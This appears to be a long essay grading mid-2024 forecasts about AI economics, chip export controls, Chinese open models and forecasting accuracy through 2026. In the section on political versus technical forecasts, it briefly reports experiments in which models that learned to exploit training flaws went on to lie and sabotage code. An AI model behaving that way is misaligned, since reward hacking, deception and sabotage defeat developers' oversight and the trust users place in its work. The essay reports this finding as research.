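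Marcus had predicted a price war, and *Prices Tumble*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes one among developers during 2024. Price wars therefore rate as "predicted", for both the event and its timing. The forecast wasn't very daring, because prices were already falling. In Epoch AI's price data, GPT-3.5's level of ability had become ten times cheaper by March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo came out that November at 60 per cent below the price of GPT-4.

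Habryka and Marcus disagree about profits because Habryka counted Nvidia, which was earning enormous sums, while Marcus excluded companies that sell hardware. Marcus has the stronger case. He had predicted seven to ten comparable models and profits split seven to ten ways, so he was plainly writing about the companies that make the models, most of which lost money in 2024. He repeated the forecast for 2025 with high confidence. It seems to have held at least for Anthropic, since Willison still described its first profitable quarter as a strong rumour in the spring of 2026.

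It looks less safe for 2026. With annual revenue of $65 billion and computing costs of nearly $40 billion, Anthropic would have about $25 billion left for salaries and everything else. OpenAI and Anthropic also earn 98 per cent of the revenue among the five developers in Stanford HAI's chart, which leaves out Google and Meta, so the money is not split seven to ten ways.

The "very little moat" prediction has also been only partly right. According to Ramp's data, Anthropic charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI throughout 2026 while more businesses paid for its products. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic probably has some pricing power but that this advantage is shrinking. Habryka's point about a premium at the frontier therefore still holds, as does Marcus's point that such a premium is hard to keep.

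Research on who benefits from generative AI gives some support to Marcus's economic reasoning. Economists asked American users how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month, and estimated from the answers that it was worth $172 billion a year to them by early 2026, far more than the companies earned from them. Hypothetical answers are a shaky basis for a figure that size, but most people use these tools for free, so users must be getting a good deal of value that the developers don't collect.

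He was wrong about investors, as he admits. He had doubted that OpenAI could raise another large round, but it raised one at a valuation of more than $150 billion. He then suggested, with medium confidence, that valuations might start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's reached $300 billion that March.

### What the two camps had written

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI Snake Oil in June 2024 that GPT-4o cost "only 25% as much" as GPT-4. That was the ratio for output, and the ratio for input was lower. They thought cost was holding back agents in particular, since an agent might call a model tens or hundreds of times to finish one task. They gave reasons to expect continued pressure towards cheaper models, so falling prices rate as "predicted".

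Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that building bigger models made business sense, because ability was no longer what held back adoption. The evidence is mixed. Ramp called business use of Claude Fable 5 "mediocre" and found companies steering staff to mid-priced models, much as they would expect. But developers have kept selling expensive top models, and customers still sent those models 45 per cent of their tokens after the summer's cost-cutting. The essay does not mention the scale of investment in data centres.

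Aschenbrenner expected both falling prices and rising total spending. He noted in *Situational Awareness* that the cost of scoring 50 per cent on a mathematics test had fallen almost a thousandfold in under two years. He put algorithmic progress at half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2-fold, a year. Gundlach and colleagues happened to find the same rate for better models and software on GPQA, although they measured the cost of use and he was mainly concerned with training.

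His forecast of $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 rates as "predicted" and was probably too low, given what four companies alone plan to spend. He was less accurate about revenue. He extended the trend, a method he called naive, and got $100 billion a year in AI revenue for a company such as Google or Microsoft by mid-2026. Anthropic, which he hadn't named, is within a factor of two of that at $65 billion.

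## Were these misses unusual, or what forecasting normally produces?

Forecasters who answer questions fixed in advance also get many of them wrong, so it isn't unusual that the two camps missed several big developments in two years. But since 2022, forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities more often than they have overestimated them.

### Why any list of surprises looks like a pattern

Commentators picked out reasoning models, the chip reversals, the Gulf deals and other misses because they were surprising. If a forecaster makes 30 claims and correctly gives each an 80 per cent chance, six will still fail on average. Anyone who looks for a common theme in those six, ignoring the 24 that came true, will probably find one.

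People who know how something turned out also tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the first, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. *Hindsight bias*, an explainer, lists the four outcomes they considered: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group judged how likely each outcome was. Four other groups made the same judgments after Fischhoff told each group that a different outcome had happened.

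Students who were told that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, whether or not it really had. All the groups had read the same account, which couldn't make four incompatible outcomes all more likely, so the increase had to come from being told the outcome. Being told also changed which facts in the account seemed relevant. In the later experiments, students tried to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or as other students had. They overestimated how much they and the others would have known.

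Attempts to replicate the well-known original result have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, but the other two attempts failed, including one by Seda and colleagues in 2025. Chen's team repeated the second experiment, in which participants had to set aside what they knew, as anyone grading an old forecast also has to do.

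Fischhoff wrote in *Judgment and Decision Making* that *Pearl Harbor*, a 1962 book by the military historian Roberta Wohlstetter, had strongly influenced this research. Wohlstetter asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States. People could find plenty of warnings in hindsight, but officials at the time had received them amid a great deal of noise, other signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Several agencies each held some of the useful information, and bureaucracy and secrecy kept the agencies from combining it.

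The DeepSeek post that Aschenbrenner linked to in June 2024 now looks like an obvious warning about Chinese open-weight models, but at the time DeepSeek was one of many Chinese developers, and respectable estimates had recently put Chinese models years behind. Such noise doesn't excuse every miss. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book describes another cause, "a poverty of expectations", in which people watch for a few familiar dangers instead of the likely ones. A forecaster who never considered that a president might sell advanced chips to China for a share of the revenue made this mistake.

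In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff described hindsight bias as a form of overconfidence. People who remember the past as unsurprising don't realise how much they still have to learn, so the future keeps surprising them. The best protection is to write down a question, a deadline and a probability before the answer is known.

### What forecasters thought at the time

Some of the developments did have such questions. On 7 October 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which combines many people's estimates, asked whether a Chinese model would reach the top three on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, within 12 months (*In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model*, 2024). The combined estimate was 24 per cent in late November, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024), and one participant had estimated 4 per cent. The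 final estimate from the 88 forecasters was 30 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 took third place on 23 January 2025, less than four months after the question opened.

A common way to score such an estimate is to square its distance from the result:

score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25. The 30 per cent estimate for China's advance scores 0.49, which is poor. But events with a 30 per cent chance should happen three times in ten, so we can't conclude from one bad score that the forecasters were wrong to be doubtful.

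The score for the chip-policy forecast depends mostly on when the estimate was made. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered broad new limits on chips, cloud access or model weights that took effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025, but not controls aimed at a single country. No such limits took effect, so the final estimate of 5 per cent scores 0.0025, which is almost perfect. But the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) shows that the estimate was about 55 per cent on 9 May, four days before the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. The May estimate scores 0.30, slightly worse than an estimate of 50 per cent would have scored.

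Forecasters elsewhere were no better prepared for that decision. Early traders in a play-money market, *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?* (2025), gave a 66 per cent chance that Trump would keep the rule's main elements through July. The market had only a handful of traders, so its price is at most an illustration.

Someone who forecasts no policy change every year will usually score well but will miss the year in which the policy changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024) had a deadline of the end of 2024. The 48 forecasters' final probability was 1 per cent, and no restriction came by the deadline. The US government did restrict remote use of chips in November 2026.

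### Forecasting AI progress in 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast that year's AI progress. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded. The 421 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a representative sample. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half held a view close to that of the race forecasters, expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

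| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
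| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Respondents' forecasts were nearly exact for research problems and mathematics but too high for programming, where OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best score to 72 per cent while the survey was open. Some had argued that scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing, and that developers tune their models to this test. Epoch AI found both arguments reasonable and could not fully explain why the score stopped at 81 per cent. Taken together, the models had solved 87 per cent of the problems, but no single model had solved that many.

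Respondents expected scores on the hacking test to rise by 27 points, but they rose by 47. Few respondents who explained their answers had extended the existing trend, and many thought developers would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny. Similar reasoning may have contributed to another miss. The median respondent gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", and OpenAI did. The bigger mistake there was doubting that a model could give real help to someone with only basic training.

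The error on revenue is the most surprising, because the respondents already expected a great deal from AI. Their starting figure was out of date, since OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. But many respondents had in mind a tripling at most. Even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, that would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the test results about as accurately as those who expected them later. One-year accuracy is therefore a poor guide to who is right about AGI. AI Digest did not ask about chip policy, prices or open-weight models, so the survey can't show whether those developments would have surprised the same people.

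### What happened in longer forecasts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records on earlier questions. So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability, in per cent, that each group assigned to AI advances that later happened.

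| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

Events with a 10 per cent chance should happen about one time in ten, and all four of these happened. The same improvement in language models raised all four scores, so the errors were not independent. Still, the whole group's forecasts were much too low, and the people with the best forecasting records were furthest off.

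Both groups were too optimistic about some climate technologies, so they were not simply cautious about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram or less by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. This helps explain why Aschenbrenner did well on computing and investment, where he extended trend lines while other people argued about whether the trends could last.

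Since 2025 the institute has run a larger exercise, a three-year panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. It surveys 339 experts about once a month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In April 2026 the panel forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. The best figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so more than four-fifths of the increase expected by December had already happened. That result came less than three weeks after the survey began, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

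Experts in other studies also seem to have expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported a study in which AI crossed a threshold in early 2025 that most experts had not expected it to reach until 2030 or later. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Few experts who gave that estimate probably expected a solution within a year, though the early solution doesn't make 60 per cent a bad forecast.

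Panellists have started to raise their forecasts of AI's impact. In mid-2025, superforecasters most often expected AI to rank by 2040 as a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. By spring 2026, their most common answer was "technology of the century", like electricity.

### Kokotajlo's history of the future

Kokotajlo used a different method in August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT. In *What 2026 looks like*, he wrote an imaginary history of 2022, then continued it year by year to 2026, treating each year he had written as fact. In his account of 2025, developers have lost interest in making models bigger and instead make them run longer before they answer. He described something like reasoning models nearly three years before Aschenbrenner did.

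In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo. He had foreseen AI assistants that could browse the web and work for long periods. He had also foreseen American restrictions on chips for China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He wrongly predicted that chip factories would end the shortage by 2024, that there would be a flood of AI propaganda, and that the internet would have split into separate systems for rival political groups. Kokotajlo said he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He values the method partly for the questions it raises. For example, he thought about how chatbots would learn to describe their own feelings only when the story reached that point.

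In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded the first three years of Kokotajlo's story. The yearly figures add up to 19 predictions fully right, 9 partly right or unclear, and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 fully right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, and technical claims held up better than claims about society. The grading took about an hour, so the totals are rough, but they are still impressive for a story that Kokotajlo never presented as a list of confident predictions.

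Selection affects this case too. Kokotajlo wrote the essay for a workshop on such stories, and people return to it because so much of it came true. Authors whose stories went wrong are much less likely to be asked about them five years later. Some of the praise also comes from colleagues. Scott Alexander had already worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027* when he wrote "He got it all right" in Astral Codex Ten and then listed exceptions.

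The same reader tried using an AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to grade the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 2, its marks for correctness differed from the reader's by 0.75 on average, and it graded a prediction about 2030 as if that year had passed. It couldn't search the web, and newer models are far better. But AI models now write retrospectives too. Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis for a two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* published in March 2026. A person supplied the prompts and the framing, and Google's Gemini criticised the work in two rounds. A reader of the scorecard then pointed out that it had neglected the US–China rivalry, which is central to Aschenbrenner's argument, and its creators added a section on it. I would give its verdicts less weight than those of a person who had read the essay closely, though anyone can check the evidence it links to.

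### Is politics harder to forecast than technology?

Dubach's review of Aschenbrenner suggests that it is. Dubach found that by May 2026 most of the technical and industrial forecasts had come true or were on course. For example, Aschenbrenner expected natural gas to power American data centres. Meta has since ordered ten gas plants for a single site in Louisiana, and buyers of the largest gas turbines face waits of up to six years.

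Most of the political forecasts did not come true, and in some cases the opposite happened. Aschenbrenner expected democracies to form a coalition to develop AGI, but the US government made separate commercial deals. The Trump administration compared its Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but the mission put government laboratories to work on AI for science and did not merge the AI companies into a national project. Dubach's explanation is that a story with specific dates works well for processes that follow regular trends, such as computing and power use, but badly when elections, changes of personnel and coalitions decide the outcome.

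There is some truth to this, but the comparison is unfair in two ways. Many of the technical forecasts were due by 2026, while the main political ones run to 2027 or 2028. Some of the political claims were also proposals, so their rejection doesn't count as a forecasting error.

Aschenbrenner's technical record is also mixed. Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner's worst-aged claim is probably that AI systems would usually learn what their developers intended. In later experiments, models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training went on to lie and sabotage code. Extrapolating from trends would not have settled this technical question.

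A longer record gives no clear ranking. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. It counts a partly correct prediction as half right. This table shows its scores for some of the topics in the 2018 to 2024 reports.

| Topic | Score | Predictions | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
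| Industry | 75% | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Policy | 67% | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Research | 63% | 16 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Hardware | 44% | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Geopolitics | 38% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Investment | 38% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Geopolitics scored much lower than research, but on only four predictions. If one of the two wrong ones had come true, the score would have been 63 per cent, the same as for research. Research predictions were fully right 9 times out of 16. If geopolitical predictions had the same chance of being fully right, we would still see at most one success in four more than a fifth of the time. Policy scored slightly higher than research, and policy and geopolitics together scored 55 per cent on ten predictions, which are too few to distinguish that score from 63 per cent.

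The authors also choose and grade their own predictions. They keep the original wording and publish a reason for every grade, which makes cheating difficult, but "partly right" leaves a lot of room for judgement. Of their ten predictions from 2025, they graded two right, five partly right and three wrong. That is 20 per cent if only the fully right predictions count, or 45 per cent if each partly right one counts as half. The authors prefer bold predictions, so a low score on a topic may only mean that they took bigger risks there.

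The overall record is a better yardstick. Of 69 predictions since 2018, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. So people who follow AI for a living are wrong about a third of the time, even when they predict only a year ahead. By that standard, forecasters who wrote in mid-2024 about the next two or three years did not do unusually badly.

The authors attribute many of their misses to timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked that prediction wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

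## What blind spots do the misses share?

The misses have more than one cause. Race forecasters were most clearly wrong about open models, because they assumed know-how would stay with the companies that produced it. They were unprepared for chip sales to China and the Gulf deals because they expected governments to put security first. Normal-technology forecasters made fewer errors about rivals and governments, mostly because they wrote little about them.

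Five explanations are worth testing:

- Forecasters treated each government as a single actor that follows the logic of security.
- They assumed that know-how stays with whoever produces it.
- They judged progress by the size of training runs alone.
- They tracked what AI could do and left out what it cost.
- They forecast developments one at a time and missed the effects of each on the others.

In hindsight, it is easy to find an explanation that fits a list of surprises. A useful explanation should also let us predict which forecasters would miss which developments. If a forecaster with the supposed blind spot saw a development coming, the blind spot is a weaker explanation for why others missed it.

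### Did they expect governments to put security first?

If so, their forecasts should have failed where officials had commercial or diplomatic reasons to share technology, and should have predicted more control than officials imposed. The chip sales and the Gulf deals fit both expectations. Aschenbrenner thought officials would treat AGI as a national-security exception to the free market, but Dubach observes that the government "monetised the exception".

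Aschenbrenner wrote that he would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement" in technology. He made an exception for AGI because he classed it with weapons of mass destruction, which he thought start-ups were unfit to handle. His forecast therefore depended on officials coming to see AGI the same way. He also admired America's checks and balances, which had lasted more than 200 years. But they also leave room for disagreement, and disagreements between the White House, Congress and the departments help explain why the chip rules kept changing.

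He expected Washington to be slow and clumsy until a crisis, not perfectly rational. The rule on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, also makes sense as a security measure. But divided government can't explain why Beijing, which is far more unified than Washington, turned away most of the H200s it could have bought. A simpler explanation is that neither government acted as though AGI were two years away. On this view, race forecasters misjudged what officials believed more than how governments work.

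Only the race forecasters had this blind spot. Narayanan and Kapoor advised governments on AI but made no predictions about how governments would compete over it.

### Did they assume that know-how stays put?

A forecaster who assumes this will overestimate how long a lead lasts and how well secrecy protects it. Aschenbrenner did both when he predicted that America would have a large moat and that open models would struggle. The assumption also helps explain why he overlooked distillation. His comparison with the Manhattan Project probably encouraged the assumption. Dubach points out that a bomb needed uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which states could control, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without limit.

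Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, saw this at the time. In a July 2024 interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he called the moats of closed models "temporary" and said that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. Nvidia's chips held no real secrets either, he said, but its moat was wide because a rival would need time to build a team and catch up with the next generation. The assumption that know-how stays with the company that developed it was therefore much more accurate for chips than for models.

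A competitor can also learn a lot just from seeing that something works, and better security can't hide a product that is on sale. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said that once someone had shown something was possible, Chinese teams were confident they could work out how to do it within months. He thought they were less willing to take on problems that nobody had solved. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) has the translation.

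Narayanan and his colleagues are the main counterexample. In December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, they wrote that inside information gave AI companies an advantage of "at most a few months", because many companies were close to the state of the art and some published their models and methods. They were explaining why readers shouldn't defer to insiders' forecasts, not predicting R1, but they clearly didn't expect knowledge to stay in one place. Aschenbrenner is a partial counterexample, since he expected American secrets to reach China within two years, though mainly through theft.

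The idea of a lasting American lead has some support from China. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.AI, told the Beijing conference that the gap with America "might still be widening", because the best American models were closed and people were comparing only the open ones. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* argues that locking down the laboratories delays rivals but doesn't shut them out if a nearly equal open model appears months later. Its "Wrong" verdict on open models would go back to "Open" if those models fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

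### Did they watch only training runs?

People who judge progress by training runs are likely to miss gains from other sources, and to expect a slowdown when bigger runs stop bringing gains. This describes much of the AI industry in 2024. Narayanan and colleagues recount that three news reports that autumn described trouble with the next models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Within about a month, the dominant view switched from "scale up training" to "scale up inference", based on very little new information.

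It doesn't describe Aschenbrenner. He counted better algorithms and "unhobbling" separately from training compute, and he described reasoning models before they existed.

The explanation fits Narayanan and Kapoor's June 2024 essay better, even though they wrote it to argue against faith in scaling. They rejected the industry's forecast but still judged progress largely by training runs, so they didn't include gains from letting models think longer until December.

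### Did they leave out cost?

Ignoring cost doesn't explain the misses, because both camps had noticed falling prices by June 2024. A weaker version of the explanation is that they looked for falling prices in the wrong place. Both illustrated the fall with American models, although a price war had broken out in China that May. DeepSeek had cut the price of using its V2 model to 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's price. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then cut their own prices. Liang said in the July interview that DeepSeek still made a small profit and that the reaction had surprised him. Following the price war would have given Western forecasters an early hint of how efficient Chinese models were becoming. But missing it reflects a gap in their knowledge of China and has little to do with ignoring cost.

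### Did they forecast developments one at a time?

If forecasters considered each development separately, they could have been right about each one and still missed the combined effect. This idea is almost impossible to refute. With six developments, each could affect the other five, which gives 30 possible effects, and some of those will look important in hindsight. A fair test needs a specific chain of events with evidence for each link.

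One such chain starts with American limits on chip exports, which may have pushed Chinese developers to build more efficient models. The developers released those models openly, which spread them around the world, and the models' success changed the American debate over the limits.

Aschenbrenner guessed that export controls might triple Chinese laboratories' computing costs, and he estimated that algorithms improved about 3.2-fold a year. On those figures, the controls would set China back by about a year. He didn't consider that expensive computing might make Chinese developers better at writing efficient algorithms.

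### Did chip limits make Chinese models more efficient?

In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had "carefully aligned" each design decision with hardware constraints. V3 spreads its experts over many chips, so each token's data has to travel between them, but Nvidia had slowed the connections on DeepSeek's H800 chips to satisfy American rules. DeepSeek's software therefore processes one batch of text while moving data for another. V3 also limited how many machines could receive each token. DeepSeek removed that limit in the next version, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

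Zhao and colleagues also calculated that a model like V3 could write at most 67 tokens a second for one user over a network that carries 50 gigabytes a second. The theoretical limit would rise to about 1,200 tokens a second over the 900-gigabyte-a-second connections in one of Nvidia's newer systems.

These details show that chip limits influenced the engineering, but not that they produced DeepSeek's biggest savings. Those came from using only some of the model's parameters for each token and from compressing the data that attention stores. Both methods save money on any chip. Liang said the compression method began when a young researcher who had been studying the evolution of attention designs thought of trying an alternative. A team then spent months getting it to work. But in the same interview, Liang also said that DeepSeek needed new designs to do more "with limited resources", and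 that its problem was chip bans, not money.

Other Chinese developers credit scarcity more directly. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told the Beijing conference that developers with little computing power have to optimise their algorithms and systems together, while rich ones have little incentive to. Liang seems to have told investors in May 2026 that American companies don't develop the skill of cutting costs because they "don't have to do it". That quotation comes from The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), a translation of a leaked text that Liang has not confirmed. Two analysts quoted in CSET's *DeepSeek's release of an open weight frontier AI model* thought that limits on computing had "likely" prompted some of DeepSeek's improvements.

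Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) ran the main scholarly test in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted how often users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, "forked" a project (copied it to their own account to work on) in the weeks around four American policy decisions between August 2022 and December 2024. For projects related to language models, forks by Chinese users rose by 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. Forks by American users rose by 0.012. They also found that Chinese research on efficiency grew relative to American research after the October 2022 controls.

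They describe these results as associations, and there are good reasons not to claim more:

- They guessed each user's country from the time of day, counting activity up to a certain hour as Chinese and later activity as American. Users in Europe and India therefore count as one or the other.
- One of the four decisions was the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly funds American industry.
- Their measure of research compares numbers of contributions, not shares. Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall, so the count for efficiency could have risen even if researchers' priorities had stayed the same.
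- ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 controls and gave researchers everywhere a reason to work on cheaper language models.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) makes the best case against the scarcity argument. Over 12 years, better algorithms had halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, and American companies were also making smaller, cheaper models. A rough calculation supports this. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 6.4 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, which came out 21 months later, while halving every eight months would give a factor of 6.2. V3 also scored somewhat higher than GPT-4, so it slightly beat the trend.

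Kimi K2.5 looks more unusual. Its estimated saving over GPT-5 was more than tenfold within six months, whereas the trend would imply less than twofold. Scarcity could explain the difference, but so could distillation or an error in the estimate.

DeepSeek's efficiency has other possible causes too. Its parent company, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that such firms often run their own data centres and look for unorthodox ways to make them faster, and that this has influenced DeepSeek's methods. High-Flyer had acquired 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls began. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) credits clever chip buying, in-house expertise and many small improvements.

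Research on where efficient methods come from doesn't settle the question. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computing behind each. About half would have been possible with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, so Barnett concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow this kind of progress much. But he counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures, and he didn't test whether scarcity makes researchers more creative. Of the 17 innovations he listed for V3, only 5 came from DeepSeek, even though developers tend to cite their own work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents, but this is evidence about the chip industry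 rather than AI models.

Scarce computing power also limits research. Lin said that serving customers used most of his team's computing power, while American companies put huge amounts into research on their next models. Fewer experiments mean fewer discoveries, including discoveries about efficiency. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* cites minutes of the investor meeting, which are also unconfirmed. In them, Liang traced all the differences between Chinese and American AI to computing resources. He blamed the shortage on lower investment as well as Washington's chip restrictions.

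The controls clearly shaped how DeepSeek used its chips, and they probably led Chinese developers to work harder on efficiency. It is still unclear whether Chinese models became more efficient than they would have been without the controls.

### Did open release spread the efficient models?

The evidence for this link is much better. Besides the download figures, Jin and colleagues found that researchers in China and the United States mentioned Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. The models rarely appear in American patents, perhaps because company lawyers prefer not to name them. Training methods spread as well. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with the Muon algorithm, which the company said doubled what the model learned from each token. DeepSeek later used Muon for V4.

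Chip limits probably didn't cause the openness, though, because the developers had their own reasons to publish. Chinese policy had encouraged open collaboration since 2015, seven years before the main controls. Lin said that Alibaba published its 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model after a junior colleague pointed out that many students couldn't afford to experiment on a larger one. Liang called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek earns most of its money from businesses that pay to use the models on its servers, which also gives it a commercial reason. Controls may still have made open models more attractive to users who feared losing access to American ones.

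### Did their success change the argument over chips?

DeepSeek's R1 changed the argument over US export controls in both directions. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* used DeepSeek as evidence that "Scarcity fosters innovation" and that controls therefore undermine themselves. By contrast, The Diplomat (2025) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the policy researcher Miles Brundage wanted tighter restrictions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) took the same side as them within days of R1's release.

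The effect on policy is much less certain, and the link from DeepSeek's success to looser export rules is conjecture. RAND's February 2025 commentary called for restrictions on Nvidia's H20, and the government imposed them in April. If DeepSeek influenced that decision, its success first led to tighter rules. Officials later loosened the rules, saying they needed to keep Chinese developers on American technology. DeepSeek may have made those developers look like customers worth keeping. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* suggests that the White House was hedging by allowing chip sales on conditions. But this is an outsider's reading, and there is better evidence that lobbying and trade talks explain the same decisions.

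### What is left of the idea?

The clearest interaction between these developments is that reasoning models made efficiency more valuable, and efficiency gains then reduced the computation needed for long reasoning. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. *DeepSeek-V4* justifies its new design on the grounds that this growth was holding back models that reason at length. With a million tokens of text, the largest V4 model needs 27 per cent of its predecessor's computation for each new token and 10 per cent of the stored data. Narayanan and colleagues saw part of this in December 2024, when they wrote that, because tokens were getting cheaper so fast, it would be "a big deal" if answers kept improving up to a million tokens.

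Race forecasters did consider how developments would interact. Aschenbrenner's main argument is that computing, algorithms and automated research multiply one another. Dubach thinks a careful reader of industry sources could have worked out most of his separate predictions, and that the new part was a story, with dates, "in which they all compound". Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 scenario year by year so that each event could affect the next. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology that technology's effects on society are hard to predict because they emerge from complex interactions with people.

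A narrower version of the explanation holds up better. Aschenbrenner paid close attention to effects that would speed AI up but much less to how people might adapt to an obstacle such as a chip shortage.

### Errors and omissions

A forecaster's silence on a subject is harder to interpret than a wrong prediction, because the subject may have been outside the forecast's scope. Silence counts as a miss only if the forecaster's argument depended on that subject. Scorecards tend to overlook such misses. The two-year scorecard acknowledges that concrete claims are the easiest to grade, and none of its eight graded predictions is about chip sales or the Gulf.

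Most of the gaps in Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts are deliberate. They wrote that forecasting by scenario makes sense only within the race forecasters' view of the world. One of their few firm predictions, which could turn out to be wrong, is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They said nothing about chip exports, so they can't be wrong about them.

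The table shows which misses each explanation could account for. "Race" and "normal" stand for the two camps, and a dash means the explanation doesn't help.

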